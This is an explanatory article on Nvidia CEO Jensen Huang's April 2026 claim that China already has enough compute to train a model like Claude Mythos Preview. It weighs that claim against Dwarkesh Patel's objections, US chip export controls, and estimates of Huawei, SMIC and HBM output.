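# Jensen Huang's claim that China already has enough compute for frontier AI

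## The interview, the export controls and how AI compute is measured

In *Jensen Huang*, a podcast interview of 15 April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked the chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese laboratories and the Chinese government had the advanced AI chips to train a model like Claude Mythos Preview and run millions of copies of it. The AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos eight days before the interview and kept it from general release because of its ability to break into software. Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that the same capacity was "abundantly available in China".

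In the AI industry, "compute" means the computing power available for training and running AI models. If China already has enough of it, US limits on chip exports deprive American firms of a market and do little for safety, which was Huang's conclusion.

Patel told Huang that he had no settled view on chip sales and liked to argue against his guests. With Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a supporter of export controls, he had taken the other side. Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for PC games. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company turned towards AI after 2012, when University of Toronto researchers used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. Nvidia designs its processors and leaves their manufacture to others,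 above all TSMC in Taiwan. Its customers are now mostly data centres: Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, $89.0 billion of it from that business. (Huang resigned in November 2026 and was back in the post the same month.)

Huang had a financial interest in the answer. When the US government began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). In February 2026, Nvidia left data-centre compute sales to China out of its revenue forecast for the quarter in which the interview took place. When Patel argued that any extra compute helps China, Huang asked him to acknowledge that "any marginal sales" help the American technology industry. This interest doesn't make his claim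 false, and he also talks to chip manufacturers, memory makers and customers on a scale that few outside analysts can match.

### Why Mythos Preview came up

Anthropic introduced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the preceding weeks the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these vulnerabilities without human steering.

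Anthropic therefore gave Mythos Preview only to eleven launch partners, including Nvidia, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could find and patch flaws before similar models spread. It would not release models in this class more widely until safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

Outside testing broadly supports Anthropic's account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a review of about fifteen security benchmarks, found a major advance in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a usable attack.

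*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose language model that performed well generally and was strikingly good at security. Because Mythos Preview was not a specialised hacking tool, the dispute is about the compute for a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. By October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, to qualifying security professionals, so a country that could match Mythos Preview would have matched only the frontier of April.

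### Units and terms

Training runs enormous quantities of data through a model to adjust its internal numbers. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model for users, and the compute it requires rises with every user and every copy. Patel's question covered both. A developer has to train a given model only once, but Patel said a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, and running the larger number takes more inference compute.

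Engineers measure computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is the number it can do each second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, a little under twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of capacity used for useful work, and at 40% the same chip would perform only 4 × 10^20 FLOP in that time.

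A chip's speed also depends on the number format. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, usually with some loss of accuracy, so the same chip looks better when its speed is given for 4-bit numbers (FP4) rather than 8-bit numbers (FP8). The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, mostly uses 8-bit speeds in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), on the grounds that most training probably did not yet use the 4-bit format.

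Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk that uses a method from the research group Epoch AI, counts 1,495,352 H20s as 223,658 H100e, or about 0.15 each. It puts China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100e, including chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

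The unit leaves out much of what makes a chip useful. A processor can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply data far faster than ordinary memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which memory supplies data, measured in terabytes per second. IFP explains that processing speed usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. The H100 and the later H200 contain the same processor, so each counts as about 1 H100e, but the H200 has more and better HBM, which makes it the better chip for inference. Nvidia gave the H20 low processing speed but high memory bandwidth. Its score is 15% of the H100's, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than an H100 for serving users.

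H100e figures also don't measure interconnect, the links that carry data between chips within a rack or across a data centre. Training splits one model over thousands of chips that have to keep exchanging results, so slow links leave chips idle.

A chip's process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it, partly determines how good the chip can be. Nodes have names such as 7nm and 4nm, and a smaller number means denser, more efficient circuits. TSMC makes the H100 and H200 at 4nm. Chipmakers print the circuit patterns for the most advanced nodes with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that China cannot buy. That is why Patel described China as stuck at 7nm. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that matters most here, makes the processors for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Legacy chips, which Huang calls "mainstream chips", are made with old processes, typically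 28nm or larger, and go into cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

### US controls up to April 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. It sets technical limits, and a company that wants to sell China a chip above them needs a licence. The main steps before the interview were these:

- October 2022: the first limits, which the bureau announced in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), covered chips with both high arithmetic speed and fast interconnect. They caught Nvidia's A100 and H100.
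- Late 2022 to 2023: Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 and slower links. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second, and the A800 ran at 400, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.
- October 2023: in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) the bureau dropped the interconnect test and added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.
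- April 2025: on the 9th the government told Nvidia (2025) that the H20 needed a licence as well, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In August it allowed some H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.
- January 2026: BIS put the H200 and similar chips under case-by-case review. Until then it had applied a presumption of denial, which some lawyers call an effective bar.

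Each time the government tightened the export controls, it changed what it measured. In 2022 it measured arithmetic speed and interconnect bandwidth, in 2023 arithmetic speed and performance density, and in 2025 the H20's memory and interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia had twice designed a chip that fell just under the limits but was still useful for AI. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day". No single number captures what a chip can do, which is a problem both for export rules and for compute totals given in H100e.

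The January rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), capped shipments of a product to China at half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States. It also required the seller to certify that the exports would not delay American orders, the Chinese buyer to screen its own users, and an independent American laboratory to test samples before export. Faster chips, including Nvidia's flagship Blackwell line, stayed under the presumption of denial.

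The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. This arrangement may not survive a court challenge. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says it is debatable whether the arrangement complies with a statutory ban on fees for export licences, and identifies the Constitution's ban on export taxes as a further problem.

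By April, policy had already moved some way towards Huang's position. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is close to Huang's argument. Trade lagged behind the policy. In February the government licensed small amounts of H200s for specific Chinese customers.

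### Chips and the machines that make them

That list covers only finished chips. The United States has also restricted the means of making them from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security included both kinds of control in its 2022 package. Suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that produced advanced logic chips (16nm, 14nm or below) or advanced memory, and the bureau presumed it would deny the licence if the factory was Chinese-owned. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories develop or produce those chips.

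The bureau extended the equipment controls to more types of machine in October 2023. In December 2024, it added controls on HBM and on the tools for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The United States also negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan to align their equipment controls with its own.

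The H200 decision loosened the controls on chips, which limit what China can buy now, but not the controls on chipmaking equipment, which limit what it can make in later years. In the interview, Huang complained about lost sales of finished chips, but he thought the restrictions were pointless because China can make chips itself. Whether it can make enough good ones depends largely on how well the equipment controls have worked.

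The export controls also left a gap for remote access, which means renting computing power in a data centre abroad without importing the chips. ChinaTalk described the controls on it as weak to non-existent. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have restricted remote access, but the Trump administration rescinded it within months. Another rule addressed rented compute in November 2026.

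### Enough compute, or less compute

Huang and Patel spent much of their exchange answering different questions. Huang addressed whether China has enough compute to reach a given capability. He said China had already reached the threshold for the danger that worried Patel, "and beyond". Testing that claim requires specifying the capability, determining how much compute it takes, and establishing whether a single developer can gather that much in usable form. Chips in China that are spread across many owners and already in use may not be available to one developer.

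Patel had granted early on that China could eventually train a model like Mythos. He was asking whether having less compute slows China down. He said there is no "key threshold of compute" and "any marginal compute is helpful", because a developer with more of it can train a better model and run more copies. He wanted American companies to have a month or so to repair their software before anyone else had the same tool.

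Huang and Patel could both be right. China might own enough chips to reproduce Mythos Preview, but do so well after Anthropic and then be able to run fewer copies. Huang himself said that the United States should always be first and have more. A large count of Chinese chips therefore supports Huang's case but does not resolve Patel's worry about delay. A Chinese laboratory that complains of a shortage may still have enough compute for one such model.

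## Huang's argument and Patel's objections

Huang made his case in pieces over about 37 minutes, mostly while answering objections. Put in order from the transcript that Patel published, it goes like this:

1. Training Mythos Preview took a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary computing power.
2. China makes plenty of chips. Huang put its share of the world's mainstream chips at 60% or more, and said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips. China's 7nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, and developers trained most of today's models on Hopper.
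3. AI is "a parallel computing problem", so a developer with weaker chips can link four or ten times as many. That takes more electricity, but in China "energy's free" and fully powered data centres stand empty.
4. China has about half of the world's AI researchers, and "most of the advances in AI came out of algorithm advances".
5. China has therefore already passed the threshold for the capability that worried Patel.
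6. Withholding Nvidia's chips therefore doesn't keep that capability from China, and mainly gives Huawei the market.

Huang expects Huawei, if left alone in what he called the second-largest computing market in the world, to grow and build its own following among programmers. Chinese laboratories would then tune their models to its chips. Many of those models are open, so anyone can download and run them. If they worked best on Huawei hardware, buyers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia would have a reason to choose that hardware too. This is why he said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, released a model on Huawei chips first.

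Huang stood by the argument in May 2026, when he said that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

### Gaps between the steps

Huang uses "chips" to mean both legacy chips and AI processors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* quotes Alec Stapp, a co-founder of IFP, who called the 60% figure misleading because compute depends on operations per second, not the number of chips. A chip that controls a car window counts the same as an AI processor in that figure. China's share of legacy chips shows that it can run chip factories on a very large scale, but is little evidence of how many AI processors those factories can make.

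The Huawei figure is more relevant, but Huang made a poor comparison when he said "Millions is way more than Anthropic has". It ignores how fast each chip is and compares Huawei's sales to all its customers with a single developer's stock. Huang did say that China has "plenty of compute to aggregate" if it wants to. Mowshowitz replied that China could in theory pool its chips but wouldn't, and that it would be even more frightening if it did.

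Huang said that abundant energy "makes up for chips", but this is true only if a developer can get more chips to use the extra power. He offered China's empty data centres as a sign of spare capacity, comparing them to the country's ghost cities, but a shortage of chips would also leave data centres empty. If power is unlimited, chips are the limit on Chinese compute, and each one Nvidia sells there adds to it. Patel made this objection in the interview, and several of the people Mowshowitz quotes made it afterwards. Cheap power therefore supports the claim that China has enough compute, but weakens the claim that selling it more would change nothing.

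A better algorithm lowers the compute that a given model requires, which helps Huang's case that China has passed the threshold, but it also gets more out of every additional chip. If two countries use the same methods and one has ten times the compute of the other, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes both far more capable but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, a point that ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* makes against Huang. Patel thought China's large number of good researchers made the problem worse, because compute makes such people productive.

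Huang's conclusion about the threshold may still be true. China may well have enough 7nm chips, and one of its companies may be able to gather enough of them. But the facts he listed don't establish this without figures for Chinese AI chips, their performance when linked together and the size of the training run, and he gave almost none of these.

### What Huang granted

Huang said that the United States should be first and have the most compute, and that Nvidia gives American laboratories the first chance to buy its newest chips. He described Vera Rubin, the generation due later in 2026, as "for the United States". On sales to China, he said that "nobody's advocating all or nothing". He wanted "more balanced" regulation that would let Nvidia compete there, but didn't say what it would include.

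He also granted several points that help the other side. He said that Nvidia's chips are better than China's "on balance" and that Chinese researchers write clever algorithms "because they're limited in compute". Patel had cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's compute, and Huang later said that the United States had "100x more than anywhere else in the world". He was presumably exaggerating, but even at the ratio Patel cited, China could put a good deal more compute to use.

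Patel asked how building the world's models on American chips would prevent a Chinese cyberattack, and Huang said there was "no guarantee either way". To reduce the danger, he said, American and Chinese researchers should talk, and the two countries should agree on what not to use AI for. He also expected thousands of defensive AI agents to watch over each powerful one.

Mowshowitz supports talks with China about AI but doesn't think a promise would be enough. ChinaTalk calls Huang's answer "willfully naïve" and recalls an understanding on hacking between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that it says lasted perhaps three months. Mowshowitz asks how anyone would verify a new one. He adds that because Chinese companies release their models openly, an agreement with Beijing wouldn't restrain North Korea. This is a serious weakness in Huang's case, because dialogue has to provide all the protection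 if chip controls provide none.

### Patel's objections

Patel agreed that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, so he had little objection to the threshold itself. He gave four arguments against treating that capability as a reason to sell China chips.

- More compute always helps, so no amount counts as "enough".
- Arriving first gives American companies time to repair their software.
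- A million running copies of a model are more dangerous than a thousand.
- Chinese buyers say they are short. Patel cited the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, as naming compute as their bottleneck.

A month's lead is worth little unless defenders use it to install the repairs. ChinaTalk also doubts how much hacking tools can decide, because an AI model can't keep the Strait of Hormuz open and armed forces can respond by isolating their networks. It expects a lead in software to fade quickly. These points lower the stakes of the Mythos example, but they don't help Huang much. ChinaTalk also thinks new military technologies have the most effect when they first appear, and Patel wanted to protect those early months.

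Huang's best reply was that Patel's reasoning would also apply to many other goods. If any contribution to Chinese AI is a reason to refuse a sale, he said, "you might as well say it to microprocessors and DRAMs" (DRAM is ordinary computer memory), or to electricity. Patel answered that the United States does control the technology for making the most advanced DRAM, but this only partly answers the objection. Saying that more compute helps doesn't show how much it helps, and a government that blocked every sale that helped Chinese AI at all would have to stop most trade with China. Patel needs the further claim that AI chips matter far more than other goods. He came closer to making it near the end, when he asked Huang to weigh the benefit of sales against the harm.

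### Enough compute and more compute

Huang could be right that China has enough compute to train a frontier model, and Patel could be right that having more compute is still an advantage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a model takes 100 units of compute. Both an American developer with 50 units a month and a Chinese developer with 10 have enough to train it, but the American developer finishes in two months and the Chinese developer in ten.

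If Nvidia sells the Chinese developer chips that add another 10 units a month, the developer finishes in five months and the American lead shrinks from eight months to three. The developer can then run twice as many copies of its model as it could have without the sale. China would have crossed the same threshold anyway, but the sale lets it cross sooner and do more afterward.

Huang accused Patel of arguing from extremes, and said that for Patel to be right, the Chinese would "have to have no compute". But Patel's argument only requires that they have less compute than they would with Nvidia's chips.

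Huang could still be right that Nvidia's sales make no difference if compute stops being useful beyond some point. ChinaTalk sees no reason to expect this for armed forces or anyone else, and there is no sign of it in demand for AI chips. He could also be right if Huawei would make up the whole shortfall without those sales. If Nvidia sells 10 units and Huawei sells 10 fewer as a result, China's total stays the same, but if Huawei still sells everything it can make, the total rises by 10.

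Patel asked why Huang assumed that Huawei would replace every chip Nvidia didn't ship. Huang answered that China's chip industry is "gigantic" and that buyers of weaker chips "use twice as many". That answers the objection only if Huawei can expand its output on demand. Mowshowitz thinks both companies already sell all the chips they can produce, so an Nvidia sale to China moves a chip there. The sale may also leave an American customer with one chip fewer, since Huang said earlier in the interview that "we have a shortage of GPUs", the type of processor Nvidia makes. The certification in the January 2026 export rule is meant to prevent sales to China from reducing supply to American customers.

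### If Nvidia's chips are better

Huang said that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better, but also that the Chinese would manage just as well without them. Patel thought these claims contradicted each other. Huang saw no contradiction, because without a better option, "you'll take the only choice you have".

Huang's position is consistent as an account of what buyers do. A company that can't get an H200 buys Huawei's Ascend chips, though it might buy the H200 if it could. But it doesn't follow that the company gets as much done with the Ascend chips. Huang can hold both views if "manage" means eventually reaching the level of Mythos Preview. If it means getting there as soon and running as many copies as with Nvidia's chips, it is hard to see how Nvidia's chips are better.

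Patel objected that better chips mean more compute and so better models. Huang first replied that the chips are better because they are "easier to program". But that would still help Chinese AI, because engineers who spend less time fighting with their hardware finish their models earlier. Huang then said, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" This is probably his most defensible position, because it admits that sales help Chinese AI to some extent and claims that the gains to American technology are worth it. It also doesn't depend on China already having enough compute, since he could say the same about a country that didn't.

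In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) asked why anyone pays so much for Nvidia's chips if developers can do just as well by wiring together cheap old ones. Huang had a partial answer, which was that power is scarce in the United States, so American companies pay for chips that do more work per watt, while a country with free electricity doesn't need to. But this explains only the American purchases. It doesn't answer Smith's other question of why China would need Nvidia if it had all the compute it wanted.

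Patel also questioned Huang's hope of keeping Chinese customers. He pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without preventing strong local rivals from emerging, and that Anthropic runs its models on three different kinds of chip. Huang replied that computing platforms are much harder to leave than a brand of car, and gave the x86 and Arm processor families as examples. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers this Huang's strongest argument but thinks it works against him, because developers everywhere are already tied to Nvidia's software and China will build Huawei alternatives whether or not it can buy from Nvidia.

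### How commentators judged the exchange

Most published verdicts favoured Patel. Mowshowitz, who disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, called the claim that China has all the chips it needs "Obvious Nonsense" and accused Huang of trying to have many things both ways. Smith found the same claim "not coherent", though he said he isn't an AI researcher and couldn't judge whether many older chips can replace newer ones. ChinaTalk judged that Patel won on substance and thought Huang stretched the truth most about China's chip factories. *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, began with a slight leaning towards Huang on China sales but still came away unconvinced.

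Some of the criticism goes too far. Smith thinks Huang's remark that Chinese researchers are "limited in compute" more or less invalidates his earlier argument. The remark contradicts Huang's broad claim that China has all the chips it needs, but not his narrower claim about a single model like Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz says Huang would welcome China developing the best model if it ran best on Nvidia hardware. But when Patel described Chinese companies reaching the next Mythos first on Nvidia chips, Huang said "It's not good" and "let's not let it happen".

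Kantrowitz (2026), in *Jensen's Puzzling Logic*, thought that Huang had evaded the question about cyberattacks and that his opening claim was awkward for Nvidia, because if Anthropic could build Mythos on "mundane capacity" outside Nvidia's ecosystem, perhaps other developers don't need Nvidia either. Kantrowitz suggested that a stronger argument would have been that spreading American technology gives American values a better chance of shaping the AI people use, but that Huang may have felt unable to say this in front of a Chinese audience.

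Some serious commentators support Huang's position on chip exports. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, headlined Trump's approval of H200 sales "A Good Decision", and ChinaTalk says he agreed with Huang about chip exports in an interview of his own. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* sets out the commercial argument that Chinese companies turn to Huawei and its rival Cambricon when they can't buy Nvidia's chips. That argument doesn't depend on China already having enough compute. Mowshowitz names the commentator Ed Elson as the most serious defender of Huang's performance in the Patel interview, but wasn't persuaded. A pseudonymous writer known as teortaxes, whom ChinaTalk quotes at length, defended Huang's judgement more than his reasoning, arguing that someone with his record may be good at making decisions and bad at explaining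 them.

The lopsided score is weaker evidence than it looks. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who describes himself as an accelerationist, thought Huang mostly failed, but he also complained of a "monoculture" in which young policy researchers are rarely listened to unless they support export controls. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who has advised the White House on AI, thought people's reactions depended on whether they expected the leading laboratories to reach human-level AI or beyond within a few years. Ball and Mowshowitz disagree with Krishnan because they think Mythos is already powerful enough for compute to matter strategically.

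Krishnan's explanation fits the part of the interview where Huang asked which "critical year" Patel had in mind, and Patel said the next few. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast page made the same distinction, siding with Patel if the window is a few years and with Huang if it is a few decades. Over a few years, a delay of some months can be most of what a government hopes to gain. Over decades, China has time to build its own chips, and it matters more whose hardware the rest of the world buys.

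## How many AI chips China can make

### The 60% figure

Huang cited no source for his claim that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* suggests the figure may come from Gina Raimondo's 2024 projection about new legacy-chip capacity in China. A share of new capacity can be much larger than a share of the total. As a hypothetical example, if China had 30 of the world's 100 units of legacy capacity and 12 of the next 20 units were built there, it would have 60% of the new capacity but only 35% of the total (42 of 120 units). Neither Huang nor ChinaTalk gives a measurement of current output.

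The true share hardly matters for AI. Training a model mostly means multiplying huge grids of numbers, and a washing machine's chip lacks the arithmetic circuits, fast memory and fast links this requires. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, does about 20,000 times as much arithmetic per second as a typical 28nm car microcontroller, so matching 100,000 B200s would take two billion microcontrollers. This probably overstates the B200's speed, because ChinaTalk's own count of Chinese compute rates it at about 2.5 H100s, half the speed assumed here. Halving the speed would reduce the number to one billion microcontrollers, which would still be useless for training.

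But this rebuttal covers only part of what Huang said. He also claimed that China has plenty of 7nm logic and HBM2, an older generation of HBM. These are the two main components of an AI chip, and the evidence on them is quite different.

### Processors from SMIC

Huawei's Ascend chips are made in three stages. A chip factory prints processors, called logic dies, on a silicon wafer. A memory company stacks memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The scarcest component limits how many chips can be finished.

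SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints its finest patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia is using for Rubin.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because AI dies are larger. If defects fall at random, the expected yield is e^(−DA), where D is defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12%.

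This probably explains why Huawei's newest chip has smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise yield from about 18% to 35%, and a standard 300 mm wafer would produce roughly 50 good dies instead of 14. But the 950 is also a weaker chip, at about 0.5 H100e compared with about 0.77 for the 910C. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire interpreted the drop in performance as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips domestically.

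Huang has a reasonable case on the quantity of logic, though. Dylan Patel (not the interviewer), Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated SMIC's capacity in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They put it at 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, and expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They also thought SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend production. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies. At 50 good dies per wafer, that is about 43,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's forecast capacity.

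That sum depends on a yield that nobody outside the companies can check. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said China's advanced chip capacity can't meet the needs of both phones and AI chips. If he is right, either SMIC's capacity or yield is lower than these forecasts imply, or phones take up most of the capacity.

### The dies that came from TSMC

The Taiwanese company TSMC made much of the logic in Huawei's chips up to 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI says that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7nm wafers through a shell company, Sophgo. A teardown of Huawei's 910C showed TSMC logic dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

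Past Ascend production is a poor guide to what SMIC can make because this stockpile is so large. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the one-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the two-die 910C. Those chips needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies, before packaging losses, so the TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei made in both years.

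Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, though many of the dies would have to wait for memory. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in finished 910Bs and 910Cs. These views are far apart, and production totals up to 2025 can't settle which is right.

The record year for Huawei that Huang described in April relied heavily on Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. The 2026 figures are more informative about Chinese production, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of the year, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC. If Huawei ships about a million 950s in 2026, that would show SMIC can make AI processors in quantity.

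### Memory

Huang's claim about HBM2 was close to the truth in 2025 because China still had a stockpile of imported memory, though it was about to run out. The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China seven million stacks in the month between and 11.4 million altogether, mostly HBM2E, an improved version of HBM2. Counting other suppliers, China got 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each.

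China was using up this stock much faster than it could replace it. Epoch AI estimates that at the start of 2026 Huawei had enough left for 280,000 more 910Cs, or 430,000 if it had used HBM smuggled in during 2025 in place of some of the stockpile. Epoch expects the stock to be gone by the end of 2026. China's requests in trade talks also point to a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues note that it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

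The replacement has to come mainly from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August 2026 that the company had begun making HBM3E, a much newer generation, in small quantities. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays a late-October Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, against about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. In testing, it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT still planned to start limited production within two months. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, links the decision to go ahead despite the low yields to a memory shortage in China and restrictions on imported equipment.

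Huawei has also designed a chip to work around the shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that have the same logic but different memory. The 950DT has fast memory for work that depends on it, while the 950PR has slower memory. Epoch AI thinks the slower memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. Huawei aims the 950PR at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt before it starts to answer. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so slow memory limits it less. According to Epoch AI, 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei will make in 2026 will be 950PRs.

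Epoch AI bases its estimate for 2026 on the memory available for each type of chip. The H100e column uses the conversion factors above, and its total differs slightly from Epoch AI's 880,000 because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
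| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Only about one in six Ascend chips uses Chinese-made HBM. A third of the chips use foreign memory, and they provide more than 40% of the compute. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

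The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip, so memory that CXMT starts making in November or December can't reach a customer in 2026. Those 950DTs would need HBM of at least HBM3 class from wafers that CXMT or XMC started by about July. If that memory wasn't available in large quantities, Huawei would make closer to 1.26 million chips, or 760,000 H100e.

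Packaging looks like a smaller constraint for now. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed, and Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience. But a failed package wastes the processors and scarce memory inside it, so each failure wastes more as Huawei puts more chips in each package.

### Huawei's "millions" and the published estimates

Huang said that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in a record year. Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues both put Huawei's 2025 total at about 800,000. "Millions" would be about right for logic dies, if SMIC made as many as Patel and colleagues expected, or for all the AI chips that Chinese companies had made by early 2026. ChinaTalk's figures for each maker add up to about 2.4 million, roughly half of them from Huawei. Many of the non-Huawei chips are weak, and all the chips together amount to about 904,000 H100e,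 with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million.

Estimates of annual output have varied widely. The conversions to H100e below use 0.77 for a 910C, 0.5 for a 950 and 0.34 for a 910B, and treat every chip in the Commerce Department's figure as a 910C.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire (all Chinese makers) | 2025 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 2025 | 400,000 | 310,000 |
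| McGuire, high case | 2025 | 800,000 | 610,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 190,000–230,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 910C only | 2026 | 300,000–600,000 | 230,000–460,000 |
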